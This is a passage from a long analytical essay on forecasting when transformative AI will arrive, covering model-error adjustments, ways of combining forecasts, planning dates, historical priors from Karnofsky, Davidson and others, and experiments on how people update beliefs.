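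For a timeline forecast, let $X$ be arrival within $t$ years. Applying the formula at every $t$ gives the mixture above, with $w=q$. So the weight on the sceptical forecast should be the chance that the model is unsound, and the sceptical forecast should be what the author would believe if she learned that the model was unsound.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the first of these by splitting it into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. The model was inadequate in the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers knew the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin relied on an inadequate theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before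 anybody knew about radioactive heating.

The error rates that Ord and colleagues collect vary widely. One analysis of biomedical papers, which adjusted for how closely different journals are scrutinised, put the retraction rate between 0.1% and 1%. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

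At the low end of that range, model error hardly affects a median. A 1% weight on the sceptical forecast moves the median in the example by two weeks. But it more than doubles the chance that transformative AI takes longer than 30 years, from 0.5% to 1.3%, because the model gave that outcome so little probability. Ord and colleagues likewise argue, about catastrophes, that allowing for a flawed argument matters most when the argument gives an extreme probability, and that it might change a moderate one only from 10% to 10.001%.

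To move a median by years, then, a forecaster has to think the model's chance of failure is in the tens of per cent. That isn't absurd for a model of AI progress. If an argument has 30 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one fatal mistake is $1-0.98^{30}$, or 45%. Only fatal mistakes count, because the weight in the formula is the chance that the argument is inadequate for its purpose. The 88% figure for spreadsheets therefore doesn't justify a weight of 0.88, since many errors change the answer only slightly. Correcting the coding bug, for example, moved one of Lifland and Jurkovic's medians by nine months but left the forecast much as it was.

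The other input, the fallback forecast, is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues call the corresponding term in their collider example the most difficult component to estimate. The fallback also has a large effect on the median. Raising its hazard rate from 1% to 3% a year lowers the median of an equal mixture from 11.8 years to 8.5.

### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

Averaging a median of 5 years and a median of 69 with equal weight gives 37 years, three times as late as the median from mixing the two forecasts. Statisticians call this method quantile averaging. It averages the two dates at each level of probability, whereas mixing averages the two probabilities at each date. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes quantile averaging as averaging the curves horizontally and mixing as averaging them vertically.

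Both methods give the same mean, but quantile averaging usually gives a narrower distribution. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a general version of this under certain conditions and notes that exceptions exist. In the example, averaging the dates puts the 10th percentile at 6.3 years, compared with 2.6 for mixing. Averaging does not suit an author who believes that either the model or the sceptic is right, because neither gives much probability to year 37.

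*Forecast combinations* reports a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both mixing and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric mean of the probabilities, so a source that gives an outcome a very low probability pulls the combined probability down sharply. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they give low probabilities, and says that logarithmic pooling has typically outperformed mixing on real data. Logarithmic pooling is closely related to shrinking, which multiplies the two distributions together.

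These results should make a forecaster less comfortable about mixing by default. A sceptic who gives early arrival almost no chance may know something, and mixing lets the model's forecast override hers. But the comparisons concern several forecasters who each have information. A fallback of 1% a year that the model's author invented to cover her ignorance contains very little, so it shouldn't override the model's forecast for the early years.

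### Does doubt always mean a later date?

In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali compares Yudkowsky's view, which is that artificial general intelligence will arrive well before 2050, with a more spread-out forecast centred on about 2050. Humbali argues that to the extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his probability more evenly over the years, and that this must move his median later.

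Yudkowsky replies that, by the same argument, Humbali should consider a forecast with a median 50,000 years from now even humbler, because it is more spread out still. But such a forecast gives about a 99% chance that the technology will not arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits that this sounds overconfident. He then settles on a median about 30 years from now, which is roughly what he and his friends already think, as the most uncertain view anyone could hold.

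The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky on the main point. Widening a forecast does not change its median, and the median of a mixture of two forecasts always lies between their medians. A forecaster whose model gave a median of 100 years would have to move it *earlier* after mixing in the 1%-a-year view. Doubt about a model moves the median later only if the fallback forecast has a later median, and the choice of fallback needs its own argument.

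Yudkowsky's reason for making no adjustment at all towards the 2050 forecast is less convincing. He considers its method worthless, and a worthless method deserves no weight. But other informed people expect later dates for other reasons, and the failure of one method doesn't justify ignoring them all. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, who co-wrote the model-error paper, bases his main argument on that disagreement. He thinks that a forecaster with a narrow range of dates must believe that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. He suggests that mixing the published distributions of three experts with very different medians would give a fairly good forecast.

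Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, about twelve years away when he wrote, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. The forecast's shape is close to that of the equal mixture in the table, with an early 10th percentile and a very long late tail.

### Choosing a date to plan for

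Szilard and Fermi's disagreement over what counts as conservative is easier to handle when forecasters use one number for what they believe and another for precaution. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) states the general principle that the forecast is the whole distribution, and that choosing a single number from it is a decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

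Suppose each year of preparing too late costs $b$ and each year of preparing too early costs $a$. If someone plans to be ready at date $x$, moving $x$ one year later adds a cost of $b$ if AI has already arrived, which has probability $F(x)$, and saves $a$ if it hasn't. The best date is where these balance:

$$bF(x)=a\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(x)=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The best planning date is therefore a quantile of the forecast, and it is the median only if the two costs are equal. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies this standard result to choosing a level of protection against an uncertain hazard, where the user's ratio of costs to losses determines the quantile.

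If being late is four times as bad as being early, the right planning date is the 20th percentile. That is 2.8 years from now in the unadjusted example and 3.9 years with half the weight on the sceptical forecast. The adjustment moves the median by nearly seven years but the planning date by only about one, so a government and its critics could argue for a long time about the median without much affecting the planning date.

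This holds only if the adjustment is a mixture. Shrinking towards the 50-year prior moves the 20th percentile to 6.6 years, a six-year delay moves it to 8.8, and widening brings it forward to 1.5. An official who hears only that the forecasters "moved their median to 11 years to be careful" can't tell whether she has almost nine years to prepare or just three to four.

The rule also assumes that the damage grows steadily with each year that preparation is late. Some dangers instead do all their harm at once if people are unprepared when they arrive. If being caught unprepared causes a fixed loss $L$, and staying prepared costs $a$ a year, the time to start preparing is when the hazard rate first exceeds $a/L$. For a large enough $L$, that can be long before the 20th percentile.

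A forecaster who considers the harm of being late should still publish her actual beliefs. Readers will allow for the harm they would face themselves, so if she had already adjusted her forecast, they would correct for lateness a second time. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting 2009) quotes a warning that forecasters asked for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median, a mode or some other quantile without saying which.

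He also shows that scoring such numbers can reward the wrong person. In his simulation, an expert knows exactly how a volatile asset price is generated and reports its mean, an optimist always predicts 5, and a pessimist always predicts 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beats the expert on average absolute error, which favours medians, and the optimist wins on error relative to the forecast. An expert who knows the scoring rule in advance can beat them both by choosing the right number to report. The same problem arises when checking old AI forecasts that gave only a year.

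### Planning for more than one date

*Broad Timelines* argues that people working on AI should divide their effort among several possible arrival dates. A single planning date suits a flood wall or a law that has to take effect at some point, but work on AI can be spread out. Ord illustrates this with Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median is 2030, but the forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would probably be preparing for the wrong period.

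Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem of betting on early dates when they think they are hedging against them. His example is writing a book, which he says takes about five years to have any influence. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. He used to think it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

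The value of a project like this depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives before the project delivers results. In the running example, a five-year project keeps 50% of its value under the unadjusted model and 73% under an equal mixture of that model and the sceptical forecast. This difference could easily change which project someone chooses, even though the same adjustment barely affects the date by which a government should have its emergency plans ready.

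The 80% in Ord's example covers only the risk that the book comes out too late. He acknowledges that AI safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for timelines. This guess depends as much on people's alternatives as on AI, so a forecast of arrival dates isn't enough to check it.

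## Starting probabilities for transformative AI from history and reference classes

A forecaster needs a numerical prior to apply a burden of proof, and can derive several from history. Karnofsky's 2021 essay compared four ways of getting one. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that produced most of the reports he relied on.

He suggests that when people call a claim too wild, they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely, even if they can't find a flaw in the argument for it. For example, someone who predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years has to deal with the fact that it has gone hundreds of years without becoming obsolete.

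Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", particularly systems that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The question is how much evidence it takes to get from each prior to those figures.

### Few centuries can be the most important

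Karnofsky also claims that this may be the most important century in history. If transformative AI arrives, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that humans soon cease to be the main force in world events. If that happens, he gives at least another 50% to whatever replaces them being able to build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying through,

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\approx17\%,$$

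and he puts the overall claim at 15–30%, depending on what "most important" means.

Only one century can be the most important. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

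In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2022) argues that, before considering the evidence, it is extremely unlikely that we live at the most influential time in history, and that the evidence is too weak to overcome this low starting probability. He also argues that people's ability to influence events has been growing, so later generations will probably have more of it than we do.

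Karnofsky replies that if billions of years lie ahead, we are among the earliest humans, which makes it more plausible that our time is unusually important. He also points out that most past centuries had tiny populations and hardly any technological progress. He finds it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of beginning within the next 100 centuries. Either way, the average chance per century is about 1 in 1,000.

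This revised prior doesn't shrink as the future gets longer. The original argument assumes that one century is drawn at random from all the centuries there will ever be, so every extra century lowers the odds that ours is the one drawn. Karnofsky's version is closer to a hazard rate. The civilisation can start only once, and the centuries after it starts don't lower the odds for the ones before.

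The odds formula gives the likelihood ratio needed to get from each prior to 15%. For 1 in 1,000 it is $(15/85)\times999\approx176$.

| Prior for this century | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 80 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 176 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 17,600 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1.8 million |

To illustrate the factor of 176, suppose people in each of 1,000 centuries ask whether theirs is the one, and those in the right century are sure to find an argument as convincing as Karnofsky's. He can then claim 15% only if people in no more than five or six of the other 999 centuries would find one too. That is a high standard, but it is not absurd to think that an argument about a century with computers and spacecraft could meet it.

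*Are we living at hinge of history* (2020) quotes MacAskill as saying that reasoning which concludes that we are is more likely to have gone wrong than to be right. Karnofsky could agree, since his 15% estimate also implies that his reasoning is probably wrong. Their views are closer than they sound, because MacAskill's 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, counted anything over 10% for a century as significant credence.

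Economic growth narrows the gap further. Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the rest of history, and that it can't keep growing at the current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. According to *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, MacAskill seems sympathetic to this argument but thinks it shows only that the most important time may fall in the next few thousand years. That would be a large concession, because spreading the probability evenly over 80 centuries gives a prior of 1 in 80, and a likelihood ratio of 14 is then enough.

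MacAskill's definition of an important time is also a problem. He asks whether altruists should act now or invest their resources to have more effect later, so a time is important if it is a good time to spend. But a century could contain the decisive event and still be a poor time to spend money on it, for example because events are moving too fast to plan. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) objects that the definition leaves important ambiguities unresolved, and criticises both of MacAskill's arguments.

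None of these numbers is a prior for transformative AI. A sceptic could put the chance that this is the most important century at 1%, rather than the 17% that Karnofsky gets by multiplication, and still accept his two-thirds probability of transformative AI by 2100. She might think that humans will probably stay in charge, or that later revolutions will matter just as much. The Industrial Revolution transformed the world but was not the last development to do so. The rarity of important centuries is therefore a reason to forecast transformative AI later only if some further argument links the two claims.

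### Counting the years of failure

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), by Karnofsky's colleague Tom Davidson, offers a prior for the technology itself. Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what somebody should expect if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that it hasn't yet produced AGI.

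Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The traditional starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after $n$ failures at $1/(n+2)$. After the 64 failed years to the end of 2020, this gives 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the sixteen years to the end of 2036. But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is implausibly high for an ambitious research project.

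So Davidson replaces the opening 1/2 with a smaller number, $1/N$. With his preferred setting for how fast failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next year is then $1/(N+n)$. The chance that the next $m$ years all fail is

$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n}\times\frac{N+n}{N+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N+n+m-2}{N+n+m-1}=\frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1},$$

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of at least one success is therefore

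$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}.$$

Davidson's central choice is $N=300$, which gives $16/379$, or 4.2%, for 2021 to 2036.

With $N=300$, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Decades of failure are thus a weak argument for a low probability, because anyone who thought the problem was hard expected them anyway. To get well below 4%, a person needs to have believed before the research began that success would probably take many centuries.

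The answer depends mainly on $N$, which Davidson chooses using four reference classes. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
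| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

He considers the top row the most relevant. It is based on eleven scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. He uses a cautious estimate, partly because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The data on conjectures is the best, but it is the least relevant to AI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

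A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* says the same prior should also apply to mind reading or to medicine that outpaces ageing. Davidson's second row addresses this worry. If researchers are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each gets a generous prior, the method will predict far more breakthroughs than anyone expects. Davidson thinks this check is right in principle but has little confidence in the numbers.

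### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computing power than a year in the 1960s. To allow for this, Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He takes 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field and estimates about 11% for AI, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. Putting that into the formula gives

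$$\frac{2.5\times16}{300+2.5\times64+2.5\times16-1}=\frac{40}{499}\approx8\%.$$

The extra effort also makes the past failures count for more, which is why multiplying the effort by 2.5 doesn't multiply the chance by 2.5.

Davidson's third version counts increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. To convert between computing power and research, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition benchmark 44-fold in seven years. Total research effort roughly doubled over that period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central figure for this version is 15%, mostly because he also considers starting the count much later, on the view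 that failures on hardware far weaker than a brain are little evidence of how hard AGI is.

Davidson combines the three versions, includes a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky gives the figure for 2060 as about 13%. Counting years alone would give 4% by 2036, 10% by 2060 and 18% by 2100, so accounting for effort matters most in the near term.

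| By the end of | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% (he says "more than") | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof isn't enormous. The last column supports this conclusion, since a ratio of 8 is about as much evidence as one fairly reliable witness provides.

Evidence used to update a prior has to be new to that prior. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* lists two direct estimates that support his figures: a survey of AI researchers, and a report that compares the computing power needed for AI with that of brains and evolution. Davidson's prior already includes the growth of computing power, and his 15% draws on the same biological comparisons. He admits that using them departs from the spirit of his exercise. A forecaster who updates this prior on the biological report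 is therefore counting some of the evidence twice. The prior does not include what AI systems can do, so evidence about their abilities counts in full.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejects the whole set-up, saying it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson agrees that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic and tests an alternative in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs. If the chance of success within the first 100 years stays at 25%, requiring 100 breakthroughs raises his figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%. The figure rises because success in the 1950s and 1960s becomes nearly impossible, so the same 25% has to fall in later years. The result assumes that nobody knows how many breakthroughs are still missing, so a forecaster who can name three missing ones has a reason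 to give a lower probability.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries. Karnofsky thinks the AI he has in mind could raise this to 100% a year or more. He finds it reasonable to object that the world doesn't change that fast, and this objection makes him especially doubtful of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly sped up. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which Karnofsky cites, fits a curve to that longer record and gets explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Curves like this produce a date because each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before. At 3.5% growth the economy doubles in about 20 years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every later doubling takes 70% as long as the previous one. The total time for an endless series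 of doublings is then

$$20+14+9.8+\cdots=\frac{20}{1-0.7}\approx67\text{ years},$$

and growth passes 30% a year after about 59. No real economy can double endlessly, so the date only marks where the curve must fail.

An earlier curve of this kind failed badly. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a 1960 model in which world population became infinite in 2026. Population growth instead slowed, and a 2019 United Nations projection has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The failure matters for economic growth too, because a common explanation of its long acceleration is that more people have more ideas, which support more people. That loop weakened as people became richer and had fewer children. The world economy's growth rate has also fallen from about 6% a year in the mid-1960s to about 3%, whereas on an accelerating curve it should have risen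 as the economy doubled roughly three times.

Roodman warns that his model can't fully accommodate an event as sudden as the Industrial Revolution and says its projection should be read loosely. Researchers also disagree about whether the historical record shows steady acceleration or a few separate eras with different growth rates.

AI could restore the loop by doing the work of the missing people. But then the date of explosive growth depends on when AI can do that work, which is what the forecaster is trying to estimate. The long record is better used to show that two centuries of steady growth are a poor reason to rule out a change, though it does not settle the timing. A second report by Davidson, which Karnofsky also cites, similarly concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible this century.

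### The charge of hype

Karnofsky's fourth default is that excited technologists have always said AI was just around the corner. He relies on an Open Philanthropy review, which found that predictions of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts treated it as a medium-term prospect for a long time afterwards. By that account, there was one wave of overconfidence, which he doesn't think justifies a massive burden of proof. Unlike Davidson's reports, the review had no outside expert reviewers.

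Past forecasting mistakes are a good reason to trust AI researchers' predictions less, but a poor reason to lower Davidson's prior, because it already counts every year without AGI as a failure, whether or not anyone predicted success that year.

### How much the reference class matters

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared several forecasting models using data from 2022. Three of them are based on the historical record: Davidson's, one that counts the major insights AI has needed so far, and one that counts how many times the economy doubled between past shifts to faster growth. Although their reference classes are very different, they gave similar probabilities of transformative or general AI by 2100, at 20%, 15% and 21% respectively. Their medians differ widely, with the insights model's falling after the year 3000, but the medians lie far out in the tail, where small differences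 in probability can move the date by centuries.

For forecasts to 2100, the choice among these classes matters less than the choice to rely on history alone. The biological model, which looks at the technology in more detail, gave 78%. The choice matters more within Davidson's method, where the low and high settings give 1% and 18% for 2036, and changing $N$ from 50 to 3,000 cuts the calendar-year figure from 12% to 0.5%.

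Epoch AI's staff also weighted the models by how much they trusted each one, giving 50% to the biological model, 47% to the three historical models combined and the rest to a model of brain emulation. The biological model alone had a median of 2052 and a 10th percentile of 2031. Taking the weighted average moved the median to 2089 but the 10th percentile only to 2032. Mixing in a sceptical forecast had the same effect in the earlier invented example.

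Karnofsky doesn't say how he weighted his sources. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco tried to reconstruct his forecast from the researcher survey, the biological report and Davidson's prior. Their four ways of combining the three sources gave probabilities between 27% and 41% by 2060, below his 50%, although they still judged his figure reasonable. When they weighted each source by its precision, Davidson's prior received about 5% of the weight because its spread is so wide. That seems too little, because the spread reflects Davidson's candor about how little can be concluded from history, and a forecast isn't more trustworthy just because it is narrower.

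### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The strongest argument for a heavy burden of proof concerns a more specific claim, the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will quickly improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this hypothesis extraordinary, meaning it has a low prior, and argues that its best-known philosophical defenders haven't produced the evidence it needs.

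He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He also sets aside weaker claims about AI's effect on the economy, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. His argument therefore gives no direct reason to forecast a later date for AI as important as the Industrial Revolution. It is relevant to forecasts whose early dates depend on AI speeding up its own development.

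Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The other four are that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, that progress runs into physical limits, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. But these four are presumably why the prior is low, so a reader who lowers the probability because the hypothesis is extraordinary, and then again for each of the four, is double counting.

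On ideas getting harder to find, his main example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. That period contains about 21.5 doublings. If each one made the next harder by a factor of $2^{\beta}$, then

$$2^{21.5\beta}=18,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\beta\approx0.19,$$

and each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. Now suppose AI systems do the research. If every doubling of their ability adds more than 14% to the effective research effort, progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If it adds less, progress slows down. Thorstad's figures show that the obstacle exists, but on their own they don't show that it wins, and AI research may have a different $\beta$ from chips.

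Bottlenecks could determine how much AI speeds up growth. If nine-tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Building factories and power stations looks like one of the parts that can't be sped up. This is a serious problem for a claim of thousandfold growth, but much less of one for a timeline forecast, since AI research that went even a few times faster would bring later milestones forward by years.

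Thorstad's evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power is weaker. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially and says nobody has offered a plausible one. Time horizon is now an obvious candidate, though an AI system that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at designing its successor.

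His argument about duration is stronger. The hypothesis requires fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and early fast growth, before the easy improvements run out, is poor evidence that it will. In one model he discusses, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, which is the kind of claim that deserves a low prior.

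Thorstad hasn't softened his position. The notes to the November 2025 podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, from Into AI Safety, include the complaint that defenders of the singularity hypothesis keep retreating to weaker versions when challenged. That may be fair, but most timeline forecasts depend only on a weak version.

### Changes since 2021

Forecasters moved away from these priors soon after Karnofsky wrote. The median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2055 when he published *AI Timelines* in September 2021, and Simon and Vasco report that it was 2040 by the end of May 2022. The forecasting group Samotsvety also moved its dates earlier, and Epoch AI attributes much of the change to the group relying less on historical base rates and more on models of the technology.

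Davidson's rule moves the other way. With $N=300$ and failures counted to the end of 2025, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

$$\frac{11}{300+69+11-1}\approx2.9\%,$$

down from 4.2%. Nearly all of the fall comes from there being eleven years left instead of sixteen, since the yearly chance has barely changed, from 1/364 to 1/369. The rule has no input for how good AI systems have become. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses in 2021, when he thought it made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. As AI systems improve, the same omission increasingly makes those figures too low.

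## Experiments on how people revise beliefs and answer timeline questions

Once a forecaster has a prior, she has to move it by the right amount as evidence comes in. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, often in experiments with bags of poker chips.

### Too little movement

Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so only the surplus of four red chips matters:

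$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^4\approx29.6,\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{29.6}{30.6}\approx97\%.$$

Most people say 70 to 80%. The problem comes from the psychologist Ward Edwards. His *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) summed up many such experiments by saying that it takes two to five observations to move people as far as one should. The usual answers fit that rule. A surplus of one red chip would justify 70%, so someone who says 70% is treating four chips as one, and someone who says 80% is treating them as about one and a half.

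*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes an early version of this experiment with five students. Each student watched 24 sequences of twenty draws and gave a new probability after every chip. When the correct probability was above 99.9%, they said 80 to 90%. The experimenters had told them exactly what was in the bags, but four of the five answered with the 70/30 bags as if the more common colour made up at most 56% of the chips.

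One possible explanation is that people dislike giving answers close to 0 or 100%. Edwards and a colleague therefore had some students give odds, which have no upper limit. Those students were less conservative, but they still answered as if the 70/30 bags were 56/44 or 57/43, compared with 55/45 for students who gave probabilities. Edwards came to think that people understand what each chip means but combine several poorly. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, instead attributed the conservatism to how people report their beliefs.

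In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994), Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued for a rival explanation, that random errors can make answers look cautious. An error can raise an answer of 97% by at most three points, but it can lower it by far more. If a person knows the right answer is 97% but loses track on a quarter of the trials and says 50%, her average answer is about 85%, even though she has no tendency towards caution. Erev and his colleagues showed that the same judgments can look too cautious when researchers group them by the correct probability, and overconfident when they group them by the answer given. The judgments look overconfident in the second grouping because errors pushed some of the 97% answers up.

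Noise probably explains part of the effect, but it doesn't fit the answers of Edwards's first five students very well. Four of them gave answers that varied little and were consistently too low.

Caution also makes more sense outside the laboratory. *The importance of being conservative* proves that a person who treats related observations as independent usually ends up with odds that are too extreme, and that trusting unreliable data has the same effect. If the twelve draws were really six draws, each reported twice, the surplus would be two chips and the right answer would be 84%. Benchmark scores from similar AI models repeat information in this way, so a forecaster may be right to discount them a little.

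If people under-react to new evidence, their forecasts stay too close to their starting points. A forecaster who started by assuming that the next decade will look like the last one would then predict transformative AI too late, and moving the date later would make the error worse.

### Too much movement

But Edwards had already found that his students usually revised their beliefs too much when a piece of evidence was nearly worthless. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, likewise found that people were less cautious when each chip was less informative. For decades afterward, though, researchers mostly tested strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, note that in a review of 21 papers, no experiment with a single draw used evidence weaker than a draw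 from a 60/40 bag.

In the first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw one card from either a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The experiment varied the mix of diamonds and spades to produce sixteen strengths of evidence, from almost none to a likelihood ratio of about 20. The decks had awkward sizes, such as 1,665 cards, so that participants could see which way to adjust their estimates but could not easily work out how far. A few participants won a bonus of $10 or $100, and accurate answers improved the odds of getting $100.

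People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If $L$ is the true ratio (above 1) and $\hat L$ is the ratio people act on, the fitted curve is

$$\ln\hat L=0.88\,(\ln L)^{0.76}.$$

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 |
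| 10 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 7.6 |

The changeover comes at a ratio of about 1.8, as in a deck split 64/36. Nearly all the older experiments used stronger evidence than that, which is why they found so much caution.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people have only a rough sense of how strong a piece of evidence is, so they move their estimate of its strength towards a typical value. Participants with lower scores on a reasoning test showed the pattern more strongly, and practice weakened it. In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues report that participants who could buy cards bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

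The pattern holds outside card games. A separate group of 500 basketball fans over-reacted to a basket in the first quarter of an imaginary game, when it means little, and under-reacted to a basket in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index also move too much when the outcome is far off. Within about two weeks of an option's expiry, the excess movement disappears or reverses.

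These results suggest that AI forecasters will overreact to routine news and underreact to rare, decisive evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and reads ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they justify moving to 72%, but if she reacts to each one as the participants did, she ends at 81%. If she instead starts at 1% and sees evidence with a ratio of 99, she should move to 50%. She would reach only 14% if the fitted curve holds that far beyond the strengths tested. Her forecast could therefore be too early after a month of product launches and too late after a breakthrough, so moving every date later would correct only some of her mistakes.

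This is an inference because none of these participants was judging evidence about AI. The theory also assumes that people know which way the evidence points, and AI forecasters often disagree about that. One may read a very high benchmark score as progress and another as a sign of a poor benchmark. Where the direction is unclear, Augenblick and colleagues expect people to under-react in general. Participants who saw several cards at once also reacted less than they did to a single card of the same total strength, so a forecaster who reviews a year of AI news in one sitting may not over-react.

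Whether people under-react or over-react to evidence also depends on the kind of question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) gave people the same signals for two tasks. Participants under-reacted when they inferred the present state of something and over-reacted when they revised a forecast of a future outcome. A timeline forecast involves both tasks, because the forecaster has to judge how capable AI is now and then predict when it will reach the milestone.

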